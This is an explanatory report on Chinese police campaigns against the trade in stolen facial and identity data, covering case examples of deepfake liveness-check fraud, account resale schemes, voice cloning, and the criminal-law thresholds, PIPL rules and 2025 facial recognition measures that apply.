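# Chinese police campaigns against the illegal trade in facial and personal data

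## What are the police campaigns, and what do they target?

China's Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police ministry, runs a yearly campaign against the theft and sale of personal information. Its cybersecurity bureau leads the work, and local police make the arrests. The stolen data includes phone numbers, hotel records, and photographs of faces and identity cards. Criminals use the photographs to open accounts in other people's names or to make deepfakes (synthetic images, video or speech that imitate a real person). Nearly everything published about the campaigns comes from the ministry or from state media reporting its announcements, so the known case histories mostly give the police side.

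A draft cybercrime law, the *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (January 2026), would write the police ministry's lead role into statute. Article 4 puts the ministry in charge of preventing and controlling cybercrime and requires other authorities, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), to cooperate closely with the police.

### Why a face is worth stealing

In China, a phone number or an account on a large platform normally has to be linked to a legally identified person through real-name verification. This check takes a name and an identity-card number, and often compares a picture of the user's face with the photograph in an identity record. Because a printed photograph held up to the camera could fool a face match, many apps add a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the lens, for instance by asking the user to blink or turn their head.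 Cloud companies sell liveness checks as a service, and Li, Wang and colleagues warn in *Seeing is Living?* that deepfakes now threaten the security of these checks.

An account that has passed these checks is useful to a fraudster because an investigation leads first to the person whose identity opened it. Fraudsters can get such accounts through forgery, but it is cheaper to find someone who will look into the camera. Between April and August 2025, a gang in Cixi, Zhejiang province, advertised well-paid day jobs and asked recruits for their identity cards and faces, supposedly to register them for work. The gang used these without the recruits' knowledge to open phone numbers and social media accounts, and sold more than 20,000 of them for fraud and fake online orders. The Ministry of Public Security's *净网专项行动丨以案释法，剖析侵犯公民个人信息违法犯罪活动* (2026), which describes this case and five others from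 the Ningbo area, puts the gang's profit at over 300,000 yuan, or roughly 15 yuan per number or account.

### How a campaign works

A special campaign is a time-limited drive with set targets, announced by the central authorities and carried out by local forces. The Ministry of Public Security names the kinds of offence it wants pursued, and city and county police look for cases. Their leads often come from everyday annoyances. Police in Taiyuan began with a run of sales calls from tutoring firms, and police in Foshan with a report that an estate agency's data had leaked, according to the ministry's August 2026 list of ten cases, *净网专项行动丨公安部网安局公布打击侵犯公民个人信息犯罪10起典型案例*. The investigation may then extend far beyond the local area. Police from Yuyao, in Zhejiang, followed one leak to suspects in Inner Mongolia, Jiangsu and Shandong.

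Finally, the cybersecurity bureau publishes some of the results as "typical cases", which show what the authorities punish but are not a representative sample. Ningbo's internet police supplied the material for the six cases of June 2026, the bureau posted it on its WeChat account, and the website of the state news agency Xinhua carried it. Each description ends with advice, for example that job seekers should not scan their faces, lend their identity cards or register accounts for others. The cases therefore also serve as public warnings, and the bureau presumably chooses them with that in mind. Li and Ma (2026), in *公安部网安局发布侵犯公民个人信息违法犯罪典型案例*, report that the bureau wanted the June cases to illustrate three patterns: fake job offers, organisations that leak data through insiders or technical flaws, and companies that acquire data illegally for "precision marketing".

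The ministry runs two yearly campaigns. In Clean Net (Jingwang), police investigate online crime, including the theft and sale of personal data. In Network Protection (Huwang), they inspect organisations and impose administrative penalties on those that fail to protect their networks and data.

A single leak can bring both kinds of consequence. In the Yuyao case an e-commerce company had neglected its data security. A gang scraped its customers' identity data, and middlemen resold the data to people in loan marketing and debt collection. In August 2025 the defendants received prison terms of between one year and two months and three years and two months, with fines of up to 160,000 yuan. The company received an administrative penalty. The ministry published both outcomes under the Clean Net label, so its case lists do not keep the two kinds of enforcement strictly apart. (Regulators have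 their own operations too, such as the joint campaign on data collection that, as Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports, the internet, industry and police authorities began in April 2026.)

### From 2020 to 2026

Face data was among the targets from the start. The government website gov.cn, in its account of the 2020 campaign, lists the theft and sale of face data among the offences police uncovered, along with the misuse of old people's and children's information and privacy abuses on the dark web. In September 2021, Wang Yingwei, then head of the cybersecurity bureau, attributed the priority to public complaints, according to China Daily's *Police strengthen fight to protect personal information online* (2021). According to Newsgd's undated article *Laws helping cyberspace stay secure*, the ministry had also pursued hacking, eavesdropping equipment, secret filming and online ghostwriting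 the year before because the public had complained about them.

By 2023 face-swapping had become a public worry. That April, fraudsters used an AI-altered face to cheat a company employee in Fujian province out of 4.3 million yuan, and talk of a nationwide wave of AI fraud followed. Police told Xinhua that the talk was false and that such cases made up a very small share of fraud (*“AI诈骗潮”真的要来了？*, 2023).

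On 10 August 2023, Sun Jinfeng, political commissar of the ministry's cybersecurity bureau, announced at a press conference that police had solved 79 cases and arrested 515 people in a special operation against face-swap fraud, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police arrest 515 suspects for deep-fake fraud* (2023). Li Tong, deputy head of the bureau, said criminals work mainly from photographs, especially identity-card photographs, and combine them with names and identity numbers to get past face verification. Huang Xiaosu, a technical director there, added that AI can turn a still photograph into a moving face, which criminals need to pass liveness checks that require movement. Police and state laboratories had therefore tested the face recognition and liveness checks of widely used apps for messaging, livestreaming, shopping and payment, and had told the operators to strengthen them. These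 details come from Hunan Today's *《孤注一掷》热映,这种新型诈骗逐渐猖獗……* (2023), which reprinted a bilingual China Daily article.

Press reports differ on when the 79 cases happened. Hunan Today's Chinese text gives the date as 2020, while the English text beside it has "since 2020". Xinhua gives no dates. Global Times' *Chinese police close 36,000 personal information violation cases in 3 yrs* (2023) mentions the operation right after the Fujian fraud and presents it as a response to crimes of that kind, which suggests 2023. None of these reports quotes an official transcript, and the dates remain uncertain. 2020 alone looks least likely, because an editor may have simply dropped the word for "since" from the Chinese text.

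The 79 cases average fewer than two a month if they cover the whole period from January 2020, but about eleven a month if they all date from 2023. If they cover the longer period, they equal only about 0.2 per cent of the 36,000 personal data cases that the ministry reported for roughly the same years, though no report makes clear whether the larger figure includes them.

The same press conference dealt mostly with the ordinary data trade. *China warns crimes involving stolen personal data increasing* (Yang, 2023) reports that Sun described a division of labour in which different people steal data, resell it, process it and launder the proceeds. He said the data comes from hackers, mobile apps that collect it illegally, callers who pose as customer service staff, and insiders, meaning employees or contractors who take data from an organisation's systems and sell it.

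That pattern continued in 2025. Police released three cases that April. In one, suspects allegedly planted malware on computers at more than 50 online education and training companies, according to CCPIT's *Cases highlight need to protect personal data* (2025). A suspect surnamed Lu had moved from firm to firm in the industry and copied data from colleagues' computers onto a flash drive. The ministry also began to combine criminal enforcement with tighter regulation in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on personal data crimes, discloses typical cases* (2026).

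On 24 July 2026, Jiang Guoli, head of the ministry's Criminal Investigation Bureau, said that criminals use AI to forge identities, break into information systems and steal data or property. Some, Jiang said, imitate acquaintances or authority figures with generated images and voices. Police now run risk models that look for warning signs. China Daily's *Efforts ramped up against AI-enabled crimes* (2026) lists several: frequent video calls from unknown accounts, calls in which the other side silently records, video requests from abroad, and repeated attempts to obtain images of someone's face. The police thus treat the collection of facial images as an early stage of fraud. The models send warnings to local police, who try to reach the potential victim before money or data changes hands.

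Jiang's figures, however, cover AI-generated online rumours and inspections of AI services. Police had investigated more than 170 rumour cases in the first half of 2026 and dealt with over 190 people. Authorities had also carried out more than 600 inspections and taken over 30 administrative measures. Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026) gives no count of face-swap frauds to compare with the 79 of 2023.

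### The ten cases of August 2026

On 11 August 2026 the cybersecurity bureau published ten typical cases of personal data crime, which give a good idea of the campaign's main targets.

| Place | Source of the data | Buyer or use | Records | Sum involved (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenyang | Paid recruits with identity cards | Gambling and fraud gangs | 3,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Linxia | People who sold their own accounts or supplied phone numbers | Fraud gangs abroad | 20,000+ | 1.3 million+ |
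| Xuancheng | Flaws in computer systems | Lawyers, private detectives, information brokers | Not stated | 300,000+ |
| Suqian | Foreign social platforms | Lawyers, private detectives, information brokers | 100,000+ | 1 million+ |
| Zhoushan | Insiders in several industries; physical surveillance | Twelve clients of a detective firm | Not stated | 1 million+ |
| Foshan | An estate agency's internal system | Renovation firms | 13,000+ | Not stated |
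| Taiyuan | Staff of schools, eye hospitals and tutoring firms | Tutoring firms | 500,000+ | 300,000+ |
| Xianyang | Renovation firms; staff of government contractors, property managers and village committees | Renovation, furnishing and estate agency businesses | 6 million+ | 500,000+ |
| Neijiang | Encrypted orders on shopping platforms | Unnamed illicit businesses | 2 million+ | 8 million+ |
| Shanghai | Budget hotels | The gang's own review-rigging business | 1 million+ | 11 million+ |

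Three of the ten cases (Foshan, Taiyuan and Xianyang) involve marketing, and in these insiders do most of the stealing. The Foshan gang planted a member in a job at an estate agency to get access to its system. Others scraped the data, and the gang collected 2 per cent of each renovation contract that resulted.

In three more cases, the sellers served private detectives, lawyers and others who wanted information about a particular person. They sold hotel, vehicle and travel records, which buyers used in divorces, debt disputes and business rivalries. Prices were much higher in these cases. The Xianyang gang's six million records averaged less than a tenth of a yuan each, while the Zhoushan detectives' work averaged more than 80,000 yuan for each of their twelve clients, though that service also included GPS trackers and tailing.

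The scheme involving the largest sum fits neither group. A Shanghai company placed power-bank rental stations in cheap hotels for free and offered to improve the hotels' online ratings. In return, it demanded guests' names and check-in times, which it used to manipulate more than 100,000 reviews.

Only the Shenyang and Linxia cases involve the resale of verified accounts, and only the Shenyang description mentions people posing for identity photographs. In Shenyang, a 25-year-old surnamed Yang and a partner set up a studio and advertised well-paid part-time work. Recruits brought their original identity cards, and the studio photographed them holding the cards, linking each face to a legal identity in a single picture. The gang used these pictures to register e-commerce accounts and business licences in the recruits' names. It offered recruits 200 yuan for a first licence and another 200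 to 300 yuan after later formalities, and sold the accounts for 100 to 300 yuan each. At those prices, the scheme could make money only if each recruit yielded several accounts or the gang often didn't make the second payment. Gambling and fraud gangs ended up with the accounts and used them to process payments or launder money. Police took measures against 27 suspects.

These sums are high compared with the price of face data alone. People's Daily's *人脸信息安全保护有了新办法* (2025) mentions face data on sale at 0.5 yuan an item, so a Shenyang account sold for at least 200 times as much. The two markets differ, and a merchant account offers far more than a picture, but the gap suggests that most of the value lies in passing the check.

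None of the ten descriptions mentions a deepfake. This doesn't show that deepfakes are rare, because the bureau chose the cases and may announce face-swap fraud separately. None of the cases had reached a verdict by publication. Prosecutors had brought charges in three, police had passed four to prosecutors, and suspects in the other three were under compulsory measures, which include detention and bail. The descriptions are therefore police allegations, but they are still good evidence of what the ministry regards as the campaign's normal work, which mostly concerns lists of customers, homeowners, pupils and hotel guests.

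Clean Net covers much more than personal data. Du (2026) reported in *China’s MPS handles over 36,000 cyber-related cases so far this year* that police had handled more than 36,000 cases of all kinds under the 2026 campaign by mid-September, and had solved over 11,000 cases of online rumours that year. The campaign against data sales, which targets the trade in faces among others, is one part of Clean Net.

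## How do stolen faces, ID photos and voices end up in deepfake and account crime?

A stolen picture of a face usually changes hands several times before anyone commits a crime with it. Someone takes it from an organisation or from the person it shows, brokers resell it, and a gang with some technical skill turns it into a video or a finished account. The last buyer can open a new account in the victim's name, take over an existing one, or pose as the victim to a relative or colleague. Chinese police and courts have published a fair amount about the account crimes and much less about impersonation.

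### Where the data comes from

Global Times reported that between 2020 and August 2023 police arrested more than 2,300 insiders at telecoms operators, hospitals, insurers, estate agencies, courier firms and other businesses. Obtaining personal data can take very little skill. In Ninghai county, near Ningbo, a decorating firm's sales manager surnamed Ge got home buyers' details from a property developer's shared account and sold them to others in the trade. Police arrested 17 people and found more than 29,000 records. In Ningbo's Fenghua district, according to the Ministry of Public Security, decorating company employees collected lists of homeowners through their work and sold them in person to furnishing and renovation businesses. Police arrested 20 people.

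Neither description mentions photographs, nor do the insider cases in the ministry's August 2026 list. The evidence that insiders also sell identity photos comes mainly from police in Jiaozhou, a city under Qingdao in Shandong province. They told Xinhua that the records in their big face-swap case came from hackers abroad, who had broken into poorly protected institutions, and from insiders elsewhere, who had sold data they could access at work. According to *SPC urges personal data infringement crackdown* (Cao, 2026), China's top court has also blamed careless data management, including by some government bodies.

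Face verification systems can be a source of stolen photographs. Liu Ximing, a security specialist at the Chinese cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, told Xinhua that ordinary systems measure features such as the distance between the eyes and the line of the cheekbones, and send only those measurements for comparison. Some disreputable companies keep the whole photograph, including the background. A leak from such a company is worse for the people pictured, because a forger can animate a photograph far more easily than a set of measurements.

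Police in Sichuan province published ten data cases in August 2026. MLex's *China's Sichuan police target data theft, AI abuse in nationwide crackdown* (2026) lists insider leaks, data harvesting in rural areas, AI-enabled identity abuse and support for online fraud among the schemes. In a case from Neijiang, also in Sichuan, thieves and technicians divided the work. Four people advertised a "decryption" service to merchants on shopping and livestreaming platforms and used it to collect order data in bulk. A fifth, a 38-year-old man surnamed Xu, recovered the phone numbers and delivery addresses that the platforms had hidden. Figures from the Ministry of Public Security work out at about 4 yuan a record. Judging by the police description, these records contained no faces.

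The remaining source is the public. Some people sell their own accounts or pose for a fee, and others scan their faces because they think they are applying for a job.

### The Jiaozhou case

The Jiaozhou investigation provides the fullest published account of the trade from start to finish. The suspects used a foreign chat service to buy records, each containing a name, an identity-card number and an identity photo, for 5 to 10 yuan apiece. The records had often passed through several layers of resellers on platforms outside China. People's Daily reported a price of 0.5 yuan an item for face data alone, so the matching name and number, which a real-name check also requires, seem to add a great deal to the value of a face.

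The gang used foreign AI tools to enlarge and sharpen the photographs and add movements such as blinking and shaking the head. When a social media or short-video platform required a face check, the gang supplied the resulting video in place of a live picture, which let it register verified accounts in bulk. Liu Zhengda, who leads a squad in the city's cyber police, said many of the accounts sold for 30 to 50 yuan.

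Police arrested 14 suspects in four provinces and seized more than 80 computers and phones, 60 cloud servers and over 50,000 synthetic face videos. By then the gang had sold more than 80,000 accounts and made over 600,000 yuan. Most of the suspects were about 20 and unemployed, and the youngest had just turned 18. By June 2026 police had passed the case to prosecutors, but no court has tested the police findings.

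The figures seem inconsistent at first. Gains of 600,000 yuan from 80,000 accounts come to about 7.5 yuan per account, but at 30 to 50 yuan each, they would have brought in 2.4 to 4 million yuan.

The word "gains" may explain part of the gap. The Chinese term, *feifa huoli*, can mean profit after costs, and the gang had to pay for data and servers. But buying a new record for every account at the top price of 10 yuan would have cost 800,000 yuan. Subtracting that from the lowest revenue estimate still leaves 1.6 million yuan, well over twice the reported figure. The gang probably bought fewer records than that, since there were more accounts than seized videos and one video may have been used on several platforms.

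If the 600,000 yuan was total revenue, the business made little money. Buying one record for each of the 50,000 videos would have cost between 250,000 and 500,000 yuan, leaving at most 350,000 yuan to cover equipment and pay 14 people.

Two other explanations seem likely to matter. Liu Zhengda gave a price for "many" of the accounts, and the gang may have sold the rest in bulk to dealers for much less. Police may also have traced only some of the payments. Officers told Xinhua that the investigation was harder because the software's servers were all abroad and buyers and sellers mostly used virtual currency. Without a published breakdown, neither figure is a safe basis for estimating what such gangs earn.

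The buyers used the accounts to advertise foreign gambling and pornography sites. They were paying for verified accounts because platforms let verified users post more freely. *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), a machine-written summary from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, also connects the videos with scams. Xinhua also mentions fraud in its opening lines, but the officers it interviewed described only the advertising.

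### New accounts without a deepfake

Gangs around Ningbo produced the same goods using real people's faces. In October 2025, police in the city's Haishu district found a "studio" in a business park where middlemen sent people looking for day work. The recruits believed they only had to download and register some apps, but in doing so they completed real-name verification for social media accounts and virtual phone numbers. A man surnamed Chen and his partners resold these to account dealers at a higher price. Police arrested 14 suspects in several parts of the country between November 2025 and April 2026.

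In nearby Cixi, the gang that collected faces by pretending to register people for jobs gave all its accounts the same password before selling them. In December 2025 a court sentenced the members to prison terms of 14 to 38 months.

A liveness check offers no protection here, because the person in front of the camera is alive and matches the identity card. Better detection of synthetic video would have stopped the Jiaozhou gang but would not have helped in Cixi. The recruits also run a risk. The ministry warns that people whose accounts end up with fraudsters may look like accomplices and face legal liability.

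In Linxia, Gansu province, a gang bought existing accounts. It advertised on social media and short-video apps, offering cash for idle WeChat, QQ and Douyin accounts. It also persuaded sellers to hand over relatives' and friends' phone numbers, which it used to register more accounts. Local police discovered the gang while investigating an ordinary telecoms fraud.

The table sets the published prices side by side. They measure different things, so only large differences mean much.

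| What changed hands | Where | Yuan per item | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face data alone | Online sellers | 0.5 | Asking price |
| Name, identity number and ID photo | Jiaozhou | 5–10 | Price the gang paid |
| Social media account opened with a fake video | Jiaozhou | 30–50 | Price of many accounts |
| The same | Jiaozhou | About 7.5 | Reported gains divided by accounts |
| Phone number or account opened with a real face | Cixi | About 15 | Reported gains divided by items |
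| Accounts and phone numbers from their owners | Linxia | About 65 | Sum involved divided by records |
| Merchant account opened with a real face | Shenyang | 100–300 | Sale price |

The Cixi gang, which used real faces, made about twice as much per account as the Jiaozhou gang, which used synthetic ones. This is the only measure the two cases share. But the Cixi gang needed a steady supply of recruits, while the Jiaozhou gang could buy identities by the thousand. Not having to keep recruiting people may be the main attraction of deepfakes for account sellers.

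### Taking over an existing account

To take over an account, a criminal has to pass as its owner, and then gains access to whatever the account contains. In a case that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published in 2026, two men surnamed Zhang and Wang obtained phone numbers, portrait photos and identity details through a foreign social media app. They made fake liveness videos from the photos and broke into other people's shopping accounts. They copied delivery addresses and the contents of shopping carts, and sold both to third parties. They also passed real-name checks for paying customers.

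The court held the men liable for harming the public interest and many people's personal information rights. In China National Radio's *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！* (2026), Ye Yongqing, a judge's assistant at the court, distinguished the case from an ordinary leak, which exposes information. Ye said the men had broken the identity check itself, after which a victim may lose control of the account, the money in it and their identity. The men apparently took only data, and the radio report gives no figures for victims or earnings.

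Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, told the broadcaster that such videos work because a photograph of the victim is enough for the face match and recent AI models can supply the movements that a liveness check requires. Platforms find the videos hard to stop because they can't fully trust pictures from a cheap or modified phone, and it isn't practical to run their most thorough tests on every login. An employee of a large bank said that banks do more, and that their systems may also examine image noise, lighting, skin texture and depth.

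Wei Jiaqi, of the security company Tianyi Security Technology, also discusses the Hangzhou case in Science and Technology Daily's *“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级* (2026), and similarly thinks face recognition remains useful but platforms shouldn't treat it as absolutely reliable or depend on movement checks alone. Zhang Xiaohan advises users to turn on a further check, such as a code sent to their phone, so that a convincing face isn't enough.

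In a similar case, Hangzhou police arrested four suspects in Anhui, Guizhou and Zhejiang. The group made videos from still photographs, broke into accounts on major platforms, sold the data inside to fraud syndicates and reportedly earned 200,000 yuan, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. This is probably not the case that the court published, because the suspects are surnamed Hu, Hu, Zhang and Wu, with no Wang among them, though the shared surname Zhang leaves some doubt.

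Other offenders used the data to steal money directly. A man in Nanjing bought 1.95 million people's data, used face-swapping software to get past a financial platform's face check, and entered 23 victims' accounts. He stole 15,996 yuan and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. These details come from the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud*, another of the monitor's machine-written summaries, so they are less certain than those in a judgment or a police statement. If they are right, he made little money from an enormous amount of data, about 695 yuan per victim. The number of accounts he tried is unknown, so the figures don't measure how well the platform's checks worked.

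A university student in Changsha bought face-forging tools online and worked with fraud and money-laundering groups to take more than 50,000 yuan from victims' bank accounts, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026). The student went to prison.

Some criminals needed a fake face to recover accounts they had stolen. From July 2020 to March 2021, three men ran a service that unblocked WeChat accounts, which they advertised in QQ chat groups. Their customers, who included marketers and people in illegal businesses, had taken other people's verified accounts, which WeChat then froze for suspected violations. Only the verified owner could apply to restore an account, so the three men obtained the owners' identity numbers and photographs and made fake videos of them blinking and opening their mouths. They either unblocked the accounts themselves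 or sold the videos.

The three men each earned about 14,800 to 19,700 yuan. In July 2022 the court in Rugao, Jiangsu province, sentenced them to between eight and eleven months in prison, suspending two of the sentences, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *AI变脸“复活”被封微信号？* (2026). The case shows that people in China were already selling ready-made face videos in 2020. This makes it a little more plausible that the 79 face-swap cases police announced in August 2023 went back that far.

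### Impersonating someone the victim trusts

In impersonation fraud, the fake has to convince a person, and the sums can be much larger. The Fujian employee deceived by an AI-altered face in April 2023 lost 4.3 million yuan, about seven times what the whole Jiaozhou gang reportedly made from 80,000 accounts.

Global Times' account of the Fujian fraud leaves out whose face the criminals used and where they got it. Someone who wants to imitate a manager or a friend may find enough pictures on social media without buying any from a broker. So although the case shows how much damage an altered face can do, it doesn't connect that damage to the sale of stolen data.

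In February 2024, in a fraud in Hong Kong, outside the mainland police's jurisdiction, criminals invited an employee to a video meeting in which every other participant was a fake, including several of the company's executives. The employee transferred 200 million Hong Kong dollars before checking with head office. Gao, Sun, Cai and colleagues, who work for the Beijing police, describe the case in *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究* (2025) and add that generative AI can now produce a convincing fake from one photograph and a few seconds of sound.

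### Voices

There is much less published evidence on voices than on faces. Neither of the ministry's 2026 case lists, from June and August, mentions anyone selling voice samples, and there is no published price to compare with the 5 to 10 yuan for an identity record. Voice samples may still be sold, since the ministry chooses which cases to publish.

There is better evidence of voice cloning. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scandal* (2025) reports that people on Chinese social platforms imitated the voices of Olympic athletes and actors to promote products, which fans bought believing the endorsements were real. Recordings of famous people are easy to find, so the imitators had little reason to buy samples. In 2026, experts on a Chinese television programme demonstrated how criminals could use faces and voices for identity fraud. The OECD's *AI Misuse Leads to Biometric Data Leaks and Identity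 Fraud in China* (2026) also mentions real victims but gives no names, places or sums.

Gao and colleagues cite a case, published by national prosecutors in November 2023, in which a gang used AI "voice robots" to cheat 1,437 people out of more than 35.86 million yuan. The robots were automated callers and probably did not copy any particular person's voice, since nothing in the description suggests that they did.

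The police warning models that Jiang Guoli described in July 2026 screen for calls in which the other party silently records, which suggests that investigators expect criminals to collect voices directly from their targets. The national anti-fraud app lets users upload a suspicious recording, video or picture and checks it for signs of AI generation, according to Science and Technology Daily's *公安部：多措并举应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪* (2026).

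Weaker demand for voices may explain part of the difference between faces and voices. A face can unlock a verified account, which a gang can sell to a stranger for a known price. A private person's voice is useful mainly for deceiving people who know that person. A fraudster who has already picked a target can get a voice sample with a phone call.

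## Which laws apply, and how do the 2025 facial recognition rules fit in?

Chinese criminal law punishes people who steal, sell or buy facial data. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's general data protection law since November 2021, and the 2025 Facial Recognition Measures govern the businesses, schools and hospitals that the data can leak from.

### How criminal law treats the trade

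Article 253-1 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to sell or provide personal information illegally, or to obtain it illegally, including by stealing or buying it. A court can convict only if the circumstances are "serious". The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine, or both. In "especially serious" cases, it is three to seven years in prison and a fine. When the legislature created the offence in 2009, the ban on selling applied only to staff of government bodies and of sectors such as finance, telecoms and health care. A 2015 amendment extended it to everyone and added the three-to-seven-year range.

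The article doesn't define "serious". The Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's top prosecution office, defined it in a judicial interpretation that took effect on 1 June 2017. Their official commentary, *最高法、最高检官方解读《侵犯公民个人信息犯罪司法解释》* (2017), explains that the thresholds depend on how directly each kind of data can endanger people or their property.

| What the court counts | Serious | Especially serious |
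|---|---|---|
| Movements, content of communications, credit records, property information | 50 records | 500 records |
| Hotel stays, call logs, health data, transactions and similar information that may affect safety or property | 500 records | 5,000 records |
| Other personal information | 5,000 records | 50,000 records |
| Illegal income, whatever the data | 5,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan |

The thresholds are halved for insiders who sell data from their own jobs. These insiders tend to sell small batches cheaply at the start of the supply chain, and would otherwise often escape prosecution. For mixed batches, the percentages of each threshold are added together, so 300 health records (60 per cent of one threshold) and 2,000 phone numbers (40 per cent of another) amount to a crime. No minimum applies to a seller who knows, or should know, that the buyer will use the data to commit a crime.

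Several details about one person, such as an address, a bank card and a phone number, usually count as one record, but a record sold to two buyers counts as two.

No newer interpretation seems to have replaced these figures. On 11 August 2026, the Ministry of Public Security listed them as current law beneath its ten typical cases.

### Which threshold applies to a face

The interpretation doesn't mention faces. According to the commentary, courts may not add to the four kinds of information in the 50-record group. They may add to the 500-record group if the new item could affect people's safety or property and is about as important as the examples.

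The Supreme People's Court published Guiding Case 192 in December 2022. The defendant, Li Kaixiang, had hidden photo-stealing software in an app that claimed to rate users' looks. The court held that facial information processed or generated with facial recognition technology counts as personal information. It told judges to apply the 500-record provision to people who take such information without consent or another legal ground.

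Guiding Case 193 puts identity-card data in the same group, partly because a card shows the holder's face. Two other cases extend the offence to WeChat accounts that carry other people's information and to verification codes sold with the associated phone numbers. Courts are supposed to follow guiding cases when they decide similar cases.

An ordinary photograph from a social media page is harder to classify, because it may never have been processed with recognition technology. Lawyers also disagree about how to classify such photographs under the PIPL. In *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*, the intellectual property lawyer You Yunting (2026) describes two views. One treats every portrait as sensitive biometric data, while the other treats a portrait as sensitive only if someone uses it to identify a person or in a way that may harm their dignity. You Yunting thinks the top court leans towards the narrower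 view in its September 2026 opinion on AI disputes, although the PIPL makes this difficult to say openly. The distinction is hard to maintain for face fraud, since an ordinary photograph can be enough to make a fake liveness video.

Suppose, then, that someone sells 600 face records once each and earns 4,000 yuan.

| How the court sees the records | Result |
|---|---|
| Facial information in the 500-record group, as in Guiding Case 192 | A crime, with up to three years in prison |
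| Ordinary photographs in the 5,000-record group | No crime on these figures, because both the records and the income fall short |
| Ordinary photographs that the seller took from an employer | A crime, because 4,000 yuan exceeds the halved income threshold of 2,500 |
| Login data for payment accounts in the 50-record group | An especially serious crime, with three to seven years in prison |

A conviction under the 500-record provision is most likely if the images come from face checks or identity cards. Applying the 50-record provision has some basis, because the commentary counts data that authenticates a bank or payment user as property information. But the commentary's examples are account numbers, passwords and digital certificates, and adding faces would stretch a list that courts are not supposed to extend.

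Records are counted again for each buyer, so if the seller supplied all 600 to nine buyers, the count would be 5,400. That is enough for a conviction even if the images are ordinary photographs, and it makes the case especially serious under Guiding Case 192. A first offender who hands over all the proceeds and shows remorse may avoid prosecution or punishment, unless the case is especially serious.

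Income can also lead to a conviction when a case involves few faces. In June 2025 the top court publicised the conviction of a man surnamed Xu, who had bought images of about 130 people, according to *Personal data breach made criminal offense* (Cao, 2025). Xu used the images to unblock gaming accounts, resold them, and rented out software for getting past face checks. The number of faces was far below 500, but he had earned 6,000 yuan, which is above the income threshold, and he was sentenced to nine months in prison. A man surnamed Li, who used Xu's software, made 30,000 yuan from face images and videos but received six months, so the sentence doesn't depend on income alone.

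Large account gangs far exceed these limits. The Jiaozhou gang's reported gains, for example, were twelve times the 50,000 yuan threshold for an especially serious case.

Above that level, courts have little room to punish enormous cases more heavily than big ones. In May 2026 the top court publicised a case in which Lin and Wang had acquired more than 900 million records between 2023 and 2025. Lin acquired over 600 million of them, at least 12,000 times the 50,000 records that count as especially serious for even the least sensitive data. Cao reported that a Beijing court gave Lin seven years, the maximum, and Wang five and a half. Lin had also helped run an online group of more than 2,000 members that used the data to abuse people, which may have counted against him.

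The fines were only 70,000 and 50,000 yuan. Under the 2017 interpretation, a fine is generally one to five times the illegal income. If the court followed this rule, Lin earned between 14,000 and 70,000 yuan from more than 600 million records.

Sellers with much higher turnover have received shorter terms. In Jinhua, Zhejiang province, eleven people resold household, property and travel data from foreign databases in deals worth 1.98 million yuan. All pleaded guilty, and in November 2025 a court sentenced them to between eight months and three and a half years, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *涉网络“开盒”、“饭圈”乱象等，最高检发布案例* (2026).

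### What the PIPL requires of organisations

Article 28 of the PIPL classes biometric data, including facial data, as "sensitive personal information" because a leak can easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. An organisation may handle such data only if it has a specific purpose and sufficient need, and protects the data strictly. If it relies on consent, Article 29 requires that consent to be separate, so accepting an app's general terms is unlikely to be enough.

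Prosecutors in Shanghai's Jiading district applied these rules to a half marathon. Two photo services let runners find their pictures by face search, and strangers could browse and download them too. Runners had agreed to the use of their portraits when they registered, but prosecutors, court officials and outside experts concluded that converting a portrait into a biometric code needed separate consent. Procuratorate Daily (检察日报, 2026) reports that the organisers took down more than 800,000 old photographs and deleted about 690,000 from the 2026 race. Users now have to enter a bib number and the last four digits of an identity card to find photographs.

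Under Article 66, regulators may confiscate illegal income and fine an organisation up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct a violation. For serious violations, the limit rises to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, and responsible managers face personal fines of up to 1 million yuan. Under Article 71, criminal law applies to conduct that amounts to a crime.

Article 70 allows prosecutors, certain consumer groups and bodies chosen by the internet regulator, the CAC, to sue in the public interest when a violation affects many people. Prosecutors filed 4,086 public interest cases over personal information in the first eleven months of 2025, according to China Daily's *China intensifies crackdown on misuse of personal data* (2026). That total probably includes cases that never went to trial, such as the Shanghai one, in which prosecutors sent recommendations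 to regulators and the organisers complied.

These suits don't depend on the criminal thresholds. The Hangzhou ruling on fake liveness videos, for instance, was based on tort law. Ye Yongqing told China National Radio that the Civil Code, the PIPL and the amended Cybersecurity Law all contain rules on facial or biometric information.

The harm from a leak is hard to value in money because most victims cannot show a financial loss. In a case about stolen medical records, prosecutors based their claim on the data's sensitivity, its commercial value and the risk from its transfer abroad. In *大规模个人信息侵权中非物质性损害的要件认定及救济导向*, Duan and Tan (2024) discuss China's first civil public interest suit over facial data, decided by their own court, the Guangzhou Internet Court. They argue that an increased risk from leaked data can itself count as damage, and that a defendant who does enough to reduce that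 risk may pay less.

### What the 2025 Measures add

The *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security, turn the PIPL's general principles into detailed duties. They took effect on 1 June 2025.

An organisation that uses facial recognition must have a specific purpose and sufficient need, and choose the method that affects people least. It must explain why it needs the facial data, how long it will keep it and what the consequences may be. If it relies on consent, that consent must be separate, voluntary and easy to withdraw, and for children under 14 it must come from a parent or guardian. Before starting, the organisation must assess the risks, including theft or sale of the data, and keep the assessment for at least three years.

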